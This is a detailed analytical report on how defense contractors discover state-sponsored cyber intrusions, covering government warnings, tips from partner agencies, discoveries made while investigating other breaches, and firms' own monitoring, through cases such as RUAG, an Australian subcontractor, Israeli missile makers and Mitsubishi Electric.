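American agencies now send defense firms far more information than they did at the time of the Senate inquiry. DC3's voluntary program had 98 member companies in December 2013 and has more than 1,300 today. In 2025 it issued 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators of compromise, according to DC3's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

Each firm that receives an indicator has to check for itself whether it has an intruder, unlike a victim that is warned individually. The annual report doesn't give the number of firms that learned of an intruder this way, or the number that DC3 contacted about a specific break-in. Kalka lists some services that require less work from the firm. DC3 analyzes the logs of more than 350 contractor firewalls and automatically blocks about 46,000 threats a month. It has also developed sensors that sit on a contractor's network and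 look for unusual traffic. These tools let DC3 see some of what happens at the company's end of a connection, which an agency watching a command server can't.

Agencies also publish advisories. In August 2026, the NSA (2026), the FBI and a military cyber unit warned about QTFY, a Chinese group that targets the military and critical infrastructure. Advisories reach firms that no agency has identified as victims, but intruders can also read them and change their methods.

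The NSA helps defense contractors find weaknesses before intruders do. It has given automated testing tools to about 200 firms, which found more than 50,000 vulnerabilities and soon fixed over 70 percent of them, according to Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025). At one firm, a test took five minutes to reach more than three million sensitive documents about nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. These figures don't show that any intruder had exploited the vulnerabilities.

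About 80 percent of defense contractors are small businesses. Bailey Bickley, who runs the NSA's work with the defense industry, has found that they often think their work isn't important enough to attract a foreign state. One company she described visiting makes custom radio equipment for the military and has its headquarters in a small, cluttered office. Such a company is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to look for intruders, so a call from the government may be its only realistic chance of finding out about them.

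### How late and how vague the warnings are

The case for relying on the government is that it has sources no contractor can match. Kalka says 95 percent of DC3's threat data is not commercially available. Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors* reports that Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said combining contractors' data with signals intelligence had led to some large operations against hackers. South Korean police traced stolen files to a foreign cloud server that the victim had no reason to know about.

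Joyce's example also shows that agencies depend on what companies tell them. In the Senate inquiry, the FBI identified only about half of the 20 or more APT intrusions. DC3 learned of eight probable ones because contractors reported them. An agency can detect a break-in from outside only if the intruder uses a server, address or malware that the agency already watches. A group that sets up new infrastructure for each victim may be as hard for the FBI to detect as it is for the contractor.

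Justice Department auditors heard from 14 organizations that the FBI had notified. Seven said at least one warning had come too late, or with too little detail, for them to do anything meaningful about the intrusion. The FBI told one company about an event nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company had trouble finding logs that old and had to hire an outside firm to deal with the intrusion. FBI cyber staff at headquarters and in the field acknowledged that late warnings were a problem.

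The sample of 14 was small and included universities, public utilities and government bodies. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, the true share of victims with such a complaint could plausibly have been from about a quarter to three-quarters. Most of the 14 also thought highly of the FBI, and 13 said they volunteered information to their local field office.

The FBI's records were not reliable enough to show how long warnings usually took. Its tracking database held 20,803 notifications by December 2017, and at least 61 were dated before the incident they concerned was discovered. Of 31 field agents the auditors interviewed, 29 did not use the type of request that flagged a notification for the database. In a sample from one national security case, about two-thirds of the notifications were missing from the database. The auditors recommended that the FBI set standards for how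 quickly agents warn victims and what a warning should contain at minimum. The audit is now about seven years old, and the FBI planned to replace the database in 2019, so the FBI's performance may have changed a good deal.

The secret sources that make the government's view valuable probably also cause some of the delay and vagueness in its warnings. If the NSA finds a victim by spying on the intruders, someone has to unmask the company's name, weigh the risk to the source and write an unclassified warning that an employee without a clearance can read. An FBI agent who finds the same victim on a server seized in a criminal case can skip many of these steps. The government could shorten the delay by preparing the unclassified warning as soon as it identifies a victim, but it can't remove the risk that the warning will reveal how it knew.

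A few weeks' delay in notification can greatly limit what the company learns. Suppose a contractor keeps 90 days of logs and the FBI identifies it as a victim 30 days after the break-in. If an agent calls ten days later, the logs still cover the whole intrusion. If the approvals and the search for a contact take 70 days, the call comes on day 100, and the contractor has already deleted the logs from the first ten days. It may still find the intruder, but it has probably lost the record of how the intruder got in, and the same way in may still be open.

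## Warnings passed on by foreign intelligence and partner agencies

A government that warns a contractor may have heard about the break-in from another country's intelligence service, police or cyber center. Officials have described two possible examples in some detail. RUAG, an arms maker owned by the Swiss state, learned of an intruder in December 2015 after Switzerland's intelligence service received a tip. A small Australian aerospace firm learned of one in November 2016 after a "partner organisation" alerted the authorities. Officials have not said who the source was in either case, so neither warning is certain to have started with a foreign government.

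### Why another country may notice first

Intruder groups reuse their malware and servers, so an agency that catches a group in one country can find its victims in others. The group inside RUAG had been breaking into government bodies and companies in Europe for about a decade, according to *APT Case RUAG* (2016), the full technical report by GovCERT.ch, the Swiss government's computer emergency team. The group used the Turla family of malware. GovCERT deliberately named no culprit, but the Council on Foreign Relations' entry *RUAG espionage* lists Russia as the suspected sponsor.

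GovCERT listed 15 web addresses that the group used as command servers, many of them on legitimate sites it had hacked. Judging by their names, these included the sites of an Austrian undertaker, a German fireworks business and a Swiss school for hunting-horn players. Ten of the 15 addresses had national domain endings, from seven countries, though an ending doesn't prove where a server is. Police who find a command server in their own country may be able to copy its records under their own law, and those records can contain the network addresses of victims anywhere.

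The same connection would have looked to RUAG like an employee visiting an undertaker's website. GovCERT warned companies not to search their logs for the site names alone, because most logs may contain some of them for innocent reasons.

In other cases, GovCERT had seen the group's infection sites check each visitor's network address against a list of networks the group wanted to enter. An agency that obtained such a list would know whom to warn, possibly before the group had broken in.

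### What a warning loses on the way

Police who copy a command server might find that a computer at a foreign arms maker sent it 400 MB at 2:05 p.m. on June 3. With the server's address and the time, the firm could probably identify the computer from its logs the same day. If the police pass on only the firm's name, to protect their investigation, the firm has to search its whole network without knowing what to look for.

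Each organization in the chain can also add a delay. The one that saw the intrusion may need legal permission to share what it knows, and may want to approve any contact with the victim. In the Australian case, officials visited the firm only after the partner had cleared the visit. Any questions the firm has about the tip may have to go back through the same organizations.

Agencies share information partly because they get some in return. GovCERT described sending its findings to partners, who searched their own networks and reported back. It considered such sharing, including across borders, one of the most effective countermeasures available to victims. A group caught in one country then risks discovery in every other country where it used the same tools, and replacing them takes time and money.

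### The hint about RUAG

RUAG had more than 8,500 employees at almost 80 sites in 2016, according to GPK-N's *Standortbestimmung* (2018), a review of the case by the control committee of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The table combines GovCERT's findings with dates from the annual report of both houses' control committees (GPK, 2017). The months of the largest transfers come from Softpedia's *CERT.ch says attackers are linked to the Turla APT*.

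| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | RUAG's surviving logs begin and already show contact with a command server |
| Following eight months | The intruders send out little data |
| June to December 2015 | Large transfers in June, July, September, October and December |
| Early December 2015 | The intelligence service receives a hint and contacts RUAG |
| January 2016 | Government specialists prove that there is malware on the network |
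| January 25, 2016 | The attorney general opens a criminal case |
| March 23, 2016 | The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, secretly adopts 14 measures |
| May 4, 2016 | The media report the attack |
| May 23, 2016 | GovCERT publishes its technical report |

GovCERT could not determine how the intruders got in, because there were no older logs and RUAG had since reinstalled many of the suspicious computers. The dwell time was at least 14 months, counting from the first logs to the hint.

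About 23 GB left the network, with peaks of nearly 1 GB in a day. The average over the 16 months was less than 50 MB a day, so the busiest days had roughly 20 times the average traffic. The total includes files that the intruders sent more than once and the malware's routine signals to its servers, which inflate it. But the intruders usually compressed files before sending them, so the originals were larger. GovCERT also acknowledged that it might have missed some command servers, so the first eight months may have been less quiet than they look.

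The hint was vague. Both committee reports describe it as an indication that RUAG's computer systems might be the target of an attack. The intelligence service contacted RUAG immediately, but GovCERT's specialists, using information from both the service and the company, needed about six weeks to prove that the malware was there. It was hard to spot because it ran inside programs already running on the infected computers, so no unfamiliar program appeared.

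The intruders were most active between September and December 2015, and the warning came after at least four of the five months with large transfers had passed. Softpedia doesn't give the day of the December transfer, so it may have happened while RUAG and the government were still searching. A warning in the first eight months could have prevented most of the known losses.

None of these official accounts names the source of the tip, and it is not otherwise public. GovCERT wrote that the intrusion "was detected based upon mutual sharing of information" and thanked partner organizations throughout Europe in the same passage, so a European partner seems the most likely source. But the tip could also have come from a security company or a country outside Europe.

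### Whether RUAG missed an earlier chance

The Turla malware family was already well known by 2014. On June 10, 2016, the Federal Council told parliament that MELANI, the cyber center to which GovCERT belongs, had shared indicators of compromise for Turla with operators of critical infrastructure, including RUAG, for years. It added that companies were responsible for using these indicators. Six days later, RUAG rejected the accusation that it had failed to use them. GPK-N reported both positions without deciding between them.

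Both could be true. A malware family includes many versions that contact many servers, and the intruders at RUAG regularly updated the server addresses on the infected computers. The company could have checked every indicator it received and found nothing, because these intruders were using different files and addresses.

The six-week search is weak evidence for RUAG's side. If an old indicator had matched, specialists who had the whole collection and knew which company to search should have found the malware quickly. But some of those weeks may have gone into collecting data and arranging access.

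The government's immediate demands after the discovery included better monitoring of RUAG's systems. The defense ministry later said that lasting improvement would also require a change in the company's security culture. The ministry evidently thought RUAG's defenses had been too weak, but this doesn't show that the company ignored a particular indicator. The committee didn't publish the information needed to settle that, which includes the indicators RUAG received, when it received them and what its searches found.

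GovCERT avoided taking sides, writing that public blame is never appropriate after such an attack because any organization can suffer one, whatever its level of security. It was also confident that defenders can detect even skilled groups, because attackers make mistakes too.

### Four months of watching the intruders

Once the specialists had confirmed the malware was there, they watched the intruders before acting, partly to find out what they were after. RUAG's logs showed when data had left and how much, but not what it contained, because nobody had been recording the traffic itself. GovCERT installed a wiretap so it could see what the intruders did from then on.

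Meanwhile, the government kept the case secret. In February 2016, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence service urged the Federal Council to prepare to inform the public. In April, the delegation objected that the secrecy was hindering a systematic response. The Federal Council then lowered the classification of its measures from secret to confidential.

Two weeks later, detailed media reports ended the observation. MELANI said the reports had made its monitoring useless, according to SecurityWeek's *Attack on Swiss Defense Firm Linked to Turla Cyberspies*. Softpedia said only that they may have harmed further monitoring. The delegation and a committee of ministers later discussed how so much sensitive information had reached the media from the federal administration.

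The exposure helped other potential victims. MELANI explained that the Federal Council had the technical findings published so that organizations could check their own networks for similar infections. GovCERT knew of no other victims in Switzerland at that point, but until May any victim without access to privately shared indicators could not have searched for them.

### A dispute over the damage

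Even after the wiretap, nobody established exactly what RUAG had lost. The stolen data probably included entries from a directory that supplies the federal administration's email software, according to a government statement reprinted in m-q.ch's *Findings*. In August 2016, a group of senior security officials found no sign that the malware had been active on the government's own systems. They called the loss at RUAG significant but could not estimate the damage precisely, partly because the company had not given the defense ministry everything it wanted. RUAG said it had promised other parties confidentiality and first needed a procedure for showing their documents to officials.

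RUAG based its assessment mainly on the volume of stolen data. The ministry thought the importance of the files mattered more, and GPK-N agreed, calling the incident serious. The ministry has the better argument, since one compressed design file can be worth more to a foreign state than gigabytes of routine correspondence. But GPK-N also faulted the ministry for failing to assert Switzerland's interests against RUAG, which the country owned, Swissinfo reported.

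In January 2018 RUAG reported no direct damage beyond its spending on the response and on better security, and said that no customers had left as an immediate result. The security program was to cost about 10 million Swiss francs by the end of 2019. Separating RUAG's networks from the government's proved much harder than expected, and the ministry estimated it would take until 2023.

### The Australian subcontractor

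The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), a joint centre of several agencies, first published a short account of the second case. In November 2016, the centre learned that someone had broken into a small company with contracts linked to national security (ACSC, 2017). The intruder had been there for an extended period, had stolen a significant amount of data and was still active.

Mitchell Clarke, an incident response manager at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), gave a much fuller account at a Sydney conference in 2017. ASD is an intelligence agency that also leads on cybersecurity for government networks. According to iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans*, Clarke dated the break-in to July 2016. The "partner organisation" knew about it that month, but its legal and regulatory procedures kept it from telling ASD and CERT Australia, the agency that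 helps private companies, until the start of November. Clarke called the late warning "not the best outcome" but much better than hearing nothing.

The dwell time was therefore between three and four months, and someone outside the firm knew about the intruder for at least three of them. In the RUAG case, nobody has said how long the source of the tip knew before passing it on.

Clarke did not say what kind of organization the partner was, and the public evidence is too thin to call this a warning from foreign intelligence. Graham Cluley's *F-35 fighter jet secrets stolen from Australian defence contractor in 'extensive' hack* calls the partner a "partner agency", citing another news site, which suggests a government body. But the ACSC's list of partners includes security and telecommunications companies as well as foreign governments and police. The legal delay would fit a foreign agency,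 though a private company might also need permission before sharing information about its customers.

The victim was an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, which Clarke called a "mum and dad type business", according to SBS's *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen*. It was a subcontractor four levels below the main defense contractors and had one IT person. At the time of Clarke's talk, the IT manager had been in the job for only nine months. The firm had passed the vetting required for work on American military projects, which Clarke did not consider particularly thorough.

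When officials from the two agencies arrived at the firm one morning, they had no credentials with them, and the staff didn't believe them. The firm called both agencies' hotlines, where staff said that nobody was coming and that the visit was definitely a scam. Clarke didn't explain how the officials eventually convinced the firm. The agencies had evidently not told their hotline staff about the visit, and a more cautious company might have turned the officials away.

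The partner's tip was much more specific than the hint about RUAG. The partner reported that 8 GB of encrypted data had left what appeared to be a remote desktop server, which lets employees work from elsewhere. ASD found no evidence that anyone had misused the remote desktop service, but on the same machine it found a backdoor and a file-compression program that had arrived at about the time of the theft. The server's memory still held the command the intruder had used to pack the files. It showed that the files came from the firm's internal document site and had totalled about 30 GB before compression, which explains why press reports give the larger figure.

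ASD was lucky to find that command. The server had been running since the theft and did little other work, so nothing had overwritten that part of its memory. A restart during the partner's three-month delay would probably have erased it. Clarke said his team often finished an investigation without knowing what, if anything, the intruder had taken. The firm also had a year of monthly server backups, which helped investigators reconstruct what had happened before they arrived.

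The firm's one visible sign of the break-in was a crash of the server that controlled employees' logins, nine hours after the intruder copied the passwords from it. The crash probably looked like an ordinary fault to the IT manager, who worked alone. It left a file that later showed ASD what the intruder had obtained.

The stolen documents concerned the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport plane, a guided bomb kit and several Australian naval vessels. One was a diagram of a new ship, detailed enough to show the distance between the captain's chair and the navigator's. An ACSC spokesperson said the material was commercially sensitive but unclassified, according to SpaceDaily's *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack*. Headlines called it secret or top secret. Much of it fell under American export controls on military technology, as Zeus News' *Secret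 F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* noted.

The intruder may not have worked for a state. ASD believed it was an APT or a state group, but Christopher Pyne, then minister for defense industry, said it could have been a state, a non-state actor or someone working for another company. This uncertainty makes the case better evidence of how agencies pass on warnings than of how long state hackers stay unnoticed.

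Nobody has published figures on how often contractors learn of intruders from foreign intelligence or partner agencies. The ACSC's agencies detected 42 percent of the industry incidents they responded to, and companies reported the rest. The 42 percent presumably includes tips from partners as well as the agencies' own discoveries, and the figures cover both crime and espionage. The ACSC also cautioned that it had limited sight of what sophisticated groups were doing.

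A general warning can go out much faster than a tip about one victim. In 2017, after reports of break-ins at several global companies that manage other firms' computer systems, CERT Australia sent technical guidance to 144 potentially affected companies within three hours. Such guidance doesn't have to reveal whose network someone has been watching, or how.

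## Discovery through the investigation of another breach

An investigation of one break-in can expose others through a shared command server or an indicator of compromise. Responders dealing with one intruder sometimes find a second group in the same network.

### Calling the victims of a shared server

In 2011, the Maryland security company Cyber Engineering Services (CyberESI) was watching several legitimate servers that hackers had taken over and were using to collect data from many victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The real world consequences of an APT hack*. CyberESI could see which organizations' computers were communicating with the servers, and it phoned those organizations to warn them.

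A CyberESI employee named Bojaxhi had 25 organizations to call in a single day. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2011), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, one of them, a hedge fund, passed him to an administrative assistant, and nothing came of the call. A month later CyberESI saw the fund's computers connecting to the server again, so Bojaxhi contacted the fund again and sent records of the connections. Someone at the fund checked the firewall and saw no active connections to the server, but the fund investigated anyway. It found at least 15 compromised computers that were sending proprietary information to the intruders.

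The firewall check was a poor test. A list of active connections includes only those open at that moment, and an infected computer may contact the hackers' server for a few seconds and then make no contact for hours. The fund had to look at older records, or at the computers themselves.

### The Israeli missile-defense contractors

CyberESI discovered break-ins at three Israeli defense contractors, Elisra, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) and Rafael, by tapping into the infrastructure the hackers used to communicate. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) dates the intrusions to between October 10, 2011 and August 13, 2012. CyberESI thought the intruders were the Comment Crew, also known as APT1, the Chinese army group that Mandiant described in 2013.

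The table combines Krebs's account with the BBC's *Israeli Iron Dome firms 'infiltrated by Chinese hackers'*, which draws on a 2013 CyberESI report.

| Company | Known period of access | What CyberESI found | Company's response to reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elisra | October 2011 to July 2012, on and off | Intruders copied the email of the chief executive and other senior managers | None |
| IAI | About four months from April 16, 2012 | Intruders took more than 700 files, totaling 762 MB | Called the break-in "old news", then denied that sensitive information had leaked |
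| Rafael | No separate dates published | Intruders could turn off security software and collect passwords | Did "not recall such an incident" |

The 762 MB is a minimum. CyberESI recovered only the files it could reach from the intruders' side, and thought they were probably a small part of what IAI had lost. Its report put the total for the Israeli companies in gigabytes.

One of the files was a 900-page document with detailed schematics and specifications for the Arrow 3 missile. Joseph Drissel, CyberESI's founder, said Boeing and other American contractors had designed most of the missile's technology. Those companies could therefore lose designs through IAI's network even if nobody had broken into their own. IAI would not say whether it had told its American partners.

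IAI said that only its "civilian non-classified" network had been hacked. Even if this is true, the loss was not necessarily minor. Many of the stolen documents carried markings for American export controls, and the Australian case showed that companies can keep controlled designs on unclassified systems. IAI also claimed that no sensitive information leaked, which is much harder to believe because CyberESI had copies of the files.

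CyberESI thought the hackers wanted information about Iron Dome, Israel's defense system against rockets, but this is less certain. The files CyberESI described concerned Arrow 3, drones and ballistic rockets. Krebs counted all three companies among the builders of Iron Dome, but the BBC reported that Elisra had no part in it.

It is also unclear who first told the companies. Drissel said that neither they nor the US government responded when CyberESI alerted them. IAI told Krebs that it had reported the matter to the authorities and taken corrective action, so it may have found the intruders itself or heard about them from someone else. The four months are therefore how long the intruders had access to IAI, which is not necessarily the dwell time. Four months is about a third of APT1's average.

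According to the BBC, CyberESI tracked the hackers for eight months, so it may have known about some of the thefts while they were still going on. Neither account includes the date when the company first warned the victims, which would help show how useful this route was.

Michael Assante of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Krebs that warnings like CyberESI's typically come after sensitive data has left. This is a weakness of watching a server where intruders collect stolen files, because the observer may not learn of a victim until its files arrive. An observer could spot a victim's first connection before any theft, but only by watching the right server at that time. Assante thought warning victims before the theft might be possible, but only with tremendous investment.

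### The Russian missile maker's leaked email

SentinelOne, an American security company, learned by accident of a break-in at NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian maker of missiles and military spacecraft. Hegel and Milenkoski write in *Comrades in Arms* that they were searching for North Korean hacking activity when they found a leaked archive of the Russian company's email. The archive contained malware that resembled the tools of known North Korean groups.

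One of the company's IT workers had leaked the archive while investigating the intrusion, by uploading evidence to a private portal that security researchers around the world use, according to a 2023 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Two outside experts confirmed that the emails were genuine by checking their cryptographic signatures.

The company's staff had already noticed the intruders. In mid-May 2022 they discussed suspicious communication with unknown outside computers, and on the same day they found a suspicious program file on several internal systems. Over the following month they asked their antivirus supplier why its software had missed this activity. The dwell time therefore ended in May 2022, when the company detected the intruders through its own monitoring.

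SentinelOne's researchers identified the file as OpenCarrot, a backdoor that IBM had previously linked to the North Korean group Lazarus. They traced the suspicious traffic from the company's email server to servers used by ScarCruft, another North Korean group. Hegel and Milenkoski concluded that the company had not recognized the full extent of the break-in. They could not tell whether the two groups were working together or had separate orders to break into the same company.

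The investigators could make these links because the intruders reused a backdoor and a web address. IBM's earlier work let the investigators recognize the backdoor. The connection to ScarCruft depended partly on a mistake that the intruders made later. They stopped using their command servers on the day the staff noticed the traffic, but in February 2023 they brought back one of the old web addresses and pointed it at a server that ScarCruft was using in another campaign.

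The command servers became active in November 2021, and the backdoor's build date was December 1, 2021. Intruders can forge a build date, but this one fits the other evidence. Reuters put the dwell time at five months or more. It was probably about six months if the break-in began when the servers became active. Reuters could not determine whether the intruders took any data.

A match can also mislead investigators. In 2020, a group associated with Palestinian interests used one of the network addresses that the North Korean hackers used in 2022. Hegel and Milenkoski considered the two uses unrelated, because many hacking groups use the same disreputable hosting companies. Someone who found the address in logs from 2020 could easily blame the wrong country. An address is much more useful as an indicator if it comes with the dates when the intruder controlled it.

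### Searching for a published backdoor

In APT28's 2026 campaign, which included the break-in at the European naval shipbuilder, published research may have led investigators to more victims.

On August 27, 2026, Recorded Future publicly described Hookedge, a backdoor that APT28 had used between September 2025 and April 2026. The targets included defense manufacturers and diplomatic organizations in Romania, Spain and Türkiye. On October 20, Symantec's *Swallowtail* (2026) reported Hookedge activity at a maker of military aircraft engines, a law enforcement agency and the shipbuilder.

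APT28 infected the shipbuilder 34 days before Recorded Future published its report. If the shipbuilder had searched for Hookedge on the day of publication, it might have found the intruders then. But Antoniuk reports related activity as late as September 24, four weeks after the report. Symantec doesn't say whether it used Recorded Future's findings to search for victims or had already noticed the activity itself.

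Recorded Future published its report almost five months after the last campaign it covered. A report in June could have helped the shipbuilder block the email that let APT28 in on July 24. Recorded Future may have needed the time to connect the separate campaigns, and it noted that another research team, Lab52, had reported similar activity under a different name.

Hookedge communicated through webhook.site, a legitimate service, so Recorded Future advised organizations to also look for unusual behavior, such as the Edge browser running without a visible window. At the shipbuilder, Symantec found that the malware opened a one-pixel Edge window off the screen. Employees have no reason to open such a window, so a firm that records how programs start can search for it even if the intruders change the address they contact.

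The intruders later switched one part of the backdoor at the shipbuilder to their own server, which they used to send commands and receive stolen data. This gave investigators an address to look for at other firms, but those searches will find nothing if APT28 used the server only against the shipbuilder.

A published indicator is also less useful on machines that the victim can't search. The Hacker News (2026), summarizing a Google report on threats to the defense industry, lists edge devices as a main way in for groups linked to China. A firm that receives the fingerprint of a malicious file may have no easy way to check these devices for it. BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for long periods on equipment of this kind.

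### Several groups inside one American network

In October 2022, CISA, the FBI and the NSA published *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information*, an advisory about an unnamed American defense organization. CISA and a private incident-response company had investigated and concluded that several APT groups had probably broken into the network. Some of the intruders had been there for a long time.

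| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January 2021 | Earliest known access, to the organization's email server; the intruders search mailboxes within four hours |
| February 2021 | Intruders return and collect files, including sensitive information about contracts |
| March 2021 | Intruders exploit flaws in the email server to install 17 web shells, which let them send it commands over the web, and later add a backdoor called HyperBro |
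| Late July to mid-October 2021 | Intruders copy out the remaining sensitive files with a custom tool, CovalentStealer |
| November 2021 | CISA begins its response |
| Mid-January 2022 | Last known access |

At least nine and a half months passed between the earliest access and the start of CISA's response. By then, the intruders had finished copying files with CovalentStealer. They kept their access for about two more months while the responders worked, probably by using valid passwords.

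The investigators reconstructed much of this from the email server's logs, which showed, for example, that intruders had used a former employee's account, mostly from IP addresses belonging to a commercial hosting company. If the organization had kept logs for only the recommended minimum of 180 days, the logs available in early November 2021 would have begun in May. Investigators could still have seen the large thefts that began in July, but they would have needed other evidence of the first access and the web shells.

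According to an NSA notice, responders discovered the activity "during a hunt on the organization's network", meaning a deliberate search for intruders, including any that have not set off an alarm. Neither the notice nor the advisory states what prompted the response or which group the investigators noticed first. The case therefore supports the idea that one investigation can uncover several groups, but it doesn't prove that CISA came for one intruder and happened to find another. The advisory also doesn't attribute each event to a particular group, so it's impossible to tell which groups might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

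Investigating one breach can expose another because responders search more widely than a company's security staff, who normally mostly follow up alarms. Responders collect records from across the network and try to explain every odd login and unfamiliar file. Some of what they find may not fit the intruder they are investigating. At NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the staff had found the suspicious file and the suspicious traffic on the same day, but it took outside researchers to connect them to two different groups. A company that assumes it has only one intruder might remove that intruder's tools and leave the other group in place.

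### Why busy groups are easier to find

A simple calculation shows how much the number of victims matters. Suppose that every victim of a group has a 5 percent chance each year of catching it and exposing the server or malware that it uses against all of them. If the group has n victims, the chance that at least one of the others exposes it to a particular victim is

P(exposed through another victim) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(n − 1)

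| Victims sharing the server or malware | Chance of exposure through another victim in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 25 | 71% |

The 5 percent is only an illustration. The formula assumes that victims discover intruders independently, that every discovery leads to a warning, and that the other victims act on it. If only half of them acted, the chances in the table would be half as large. The hedge fund that passed Bojaxhi to an assistant would have counted as failing to act the first time.

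The row with a single victim is important because if a group builds its malware and sets up its servers for one company and never uses them again, no other investigation can expose the breach in this way. The intruders in the CISA case partly did this. Their version of CovalentStealer had settings specific to the victim, including the locations of its documents and login details. It uploaded the stolen files to a folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, so there was no separate collection server for a company like CyberESI to watch. Among outsiders, Microsoft was probably in the best position to notice.

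Searching for other tools from that case would have produced too many matches. Impacket, which the intruders used to move between computers, is publicly available, so finding it on a second contractor's network would by itself be weak evidence that the same group was responsible.

However, even careful groups have reused their tools and servers. APT28 has spied on governments and defense companies for more than a decade, yet its tool Hookedge shares much of its code and its basic design with Headlace, a backdoor the group was using in 2023. Recorded Future found that APT28 had refined its existing methods instead of developing new capabilities. The patient intruders at RUAG also used a malware family that specialists already knew.

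Reuse saves work, especially for a group that attacks many organizations. Recorded Future noted that using a public web service also saves APT28 some of the work of running its own servers. Hegel and Milenkoski say the North Korean groups are known for failing to keep their campaigns separate, so these groups are weaker evidence about careful intruders.

Reused code does not always expose an intruder, however, as the Turla case at RUAG showed. If a group has changed its files and addresses, a specialist usually needs a copy of the malware to recognize the underlying code, so someone has to find the malware first.

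The known examples also make reuse look more common than it is, because researchers connect break-ins by finding something that matches. If a group used different malware and servers each time, researchers would probably record its break-ins as unrelated or never hear of them. These cases are good evidence that skilled groups sometimes reuse their tools, but they don't show how many operations leave nothing for another victim's investigators to recognize.

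## Detection by the contractor's own monitoring

Some contractors find state intruders without an outside tip, as the Russian missile maker's staff did in May 2022. Three other organizations have disclosed what they noticed, in varying detail.

| Organization | First known access | What raised the alarm | Time to discovery | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Not published | A partner's account looking for data unrelated to the partner's work | "Almost immediately" | None |
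| Mitsubishi Electric | March 18, 2019 | Antivirus software flagged odd behavior on a computer in Japan | 102 days | Possibly personal data, company documents and three items of defense information |
| MITRE | December 31, 2023 | Unspecified "suspicious activity" | 92 to 110 days | Data from a research network, amount not published |

The Lockheed Martin row combines two accounts from 2011 and 2013 that may describe different attacks.

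### Lockheed Martin and the stolen login secrets

In 2011, hackers broke into RSA, a security company whose SecurID tokens display changing codes that employees enter to log in. The hackers stole the secret values that the tokens use to calculate the codes. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, they then broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers and later entered Lockheed's network as an authenticated user.

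On May 28, Lockheed Martin (2011) announced that its security team had detected "a significant and tenacious attack" a week earlier. The company said that the team had noticed it "almost immediately" and that no customer, program or personal data was compromised. It didn't say when the attackers got in or what led the team to detect them.

"We almost missed it," Steve Adegbite, Lockheed Martin's director of cybersecurity, said of the SecurID attack at a 2013 conference, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). His team first took the intruder for a new person in the department, because the login used a business partner's valid credentials, including the SecurID token. The intruder then went after data unrelated to the partner's work and tried to copy it out in stages. Lockheed's systems denied even authenticated users information they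 had no valid reason to see. The intruder's repeated failed attempts raised suspicion, because someone doing their normal job would seldom be refused.

"Almost immediately" and "almost missed it" are hard to reconcile if both describe the same attack. Adegbite dated the attack he described to May or early June, and Dark Reading mentions at least one other attempt on Lockheed at about that time. Without an entry date, outsiders cannot calculate the dwell time for either. The evidence that nothing was lost also comes from Lockheed itself. Threatpost reports that the intruders removed data in stages but got nothing sensitive, so they may have taken less important files.

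None of these accounts mentions a tip about Lockheed's network, but RSA's breach had been public for a few months, so the security team already had a reason to distrust a valid token. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012), a hearing transcript, General Keith Alexander of US Cyber Command linked the RSA theft to an attack with counterfeit credentials on at least one American defense contractor, which he did not name.

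### Mitsubishi Electric's renamed program

Mitsubishi Electric, a Japanese electronics company that also does defense work, published a much more precise chronology in its third public statement on the case, *不正アクセスによる個人情報と企業機密の流出可能性について（第 3 報）* (2020). On March 18, 2019, intruders exploited an unknown flaw in a server that managed antivirus software at one of the company's sites in China. They used the server's update function to spread to other computers there. On April 3 they attacked a similar server in Japan in the same way.

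The intruders ran their malware in memory through PowerShell, a standard Windows tool for administrators. Antivirus software traditionally compares files with a list of known malicious ones, and this method left it little to compare. But the company's software could also detect unusual behavior, and on June 28 it flagged a computer in Japan. By then the intruders had been in the company's network for 102 days, and in the Japanese part of it for 86.

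The security team did not confirm a break-in until July 8. The suspicious file was PowerShell, renamed as a web browser. The company then searched about 245,000 computers and servers for the renamed program, using a tool that tracked their software, and by July 10 had found it on several other machines. It eventually listed 132 computers as possibly infected, or about one in 1,900. By July 17 it had blocked all the outside addresses the intruders were using.

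The company needed much longer to work out what it might have lost. The intruders complicated the investigation by deleting activity logs, according to Paganini's *Mitsubishi Electric discloses data breach, media blame China-linked APT* (2020). INCIBE's *Mitsubishi Electric has been the victim of a cyberattack* (2020) puts the leak at about 200 MB.

In January 2020, Mitsubishi Electric announced that it had confirmed no sensitive defense information had leaked. It retracted this three weeks later in *不正アクセスによる個人情報と企業機密の流出可能性について（第 2 報）* (2020). While preparing a detailed report for the defense ministry, staff had found some of the ministry's "caution information" among the files the intruders could have copied. The ministry had lent this information to the company on paper, and the company later admitted that the information should have stayed on paper in a dedicated room. The ministry reprimanded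 the company over three such items, according to the company's *不正アクセスによる個人情報と企業機密の流出可能性について（第 4 報）* (2021).

It remains uncertain how serious the loss was. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the theft of specifications for a hypersonic missile, based on reports from May 2020. Mitsubishi Electric said in a brief reply, *本日の一部の報道について* (2020), that it had found no further possible leaks since February. It did not say whether the missile specifications were part of what it had already reported.

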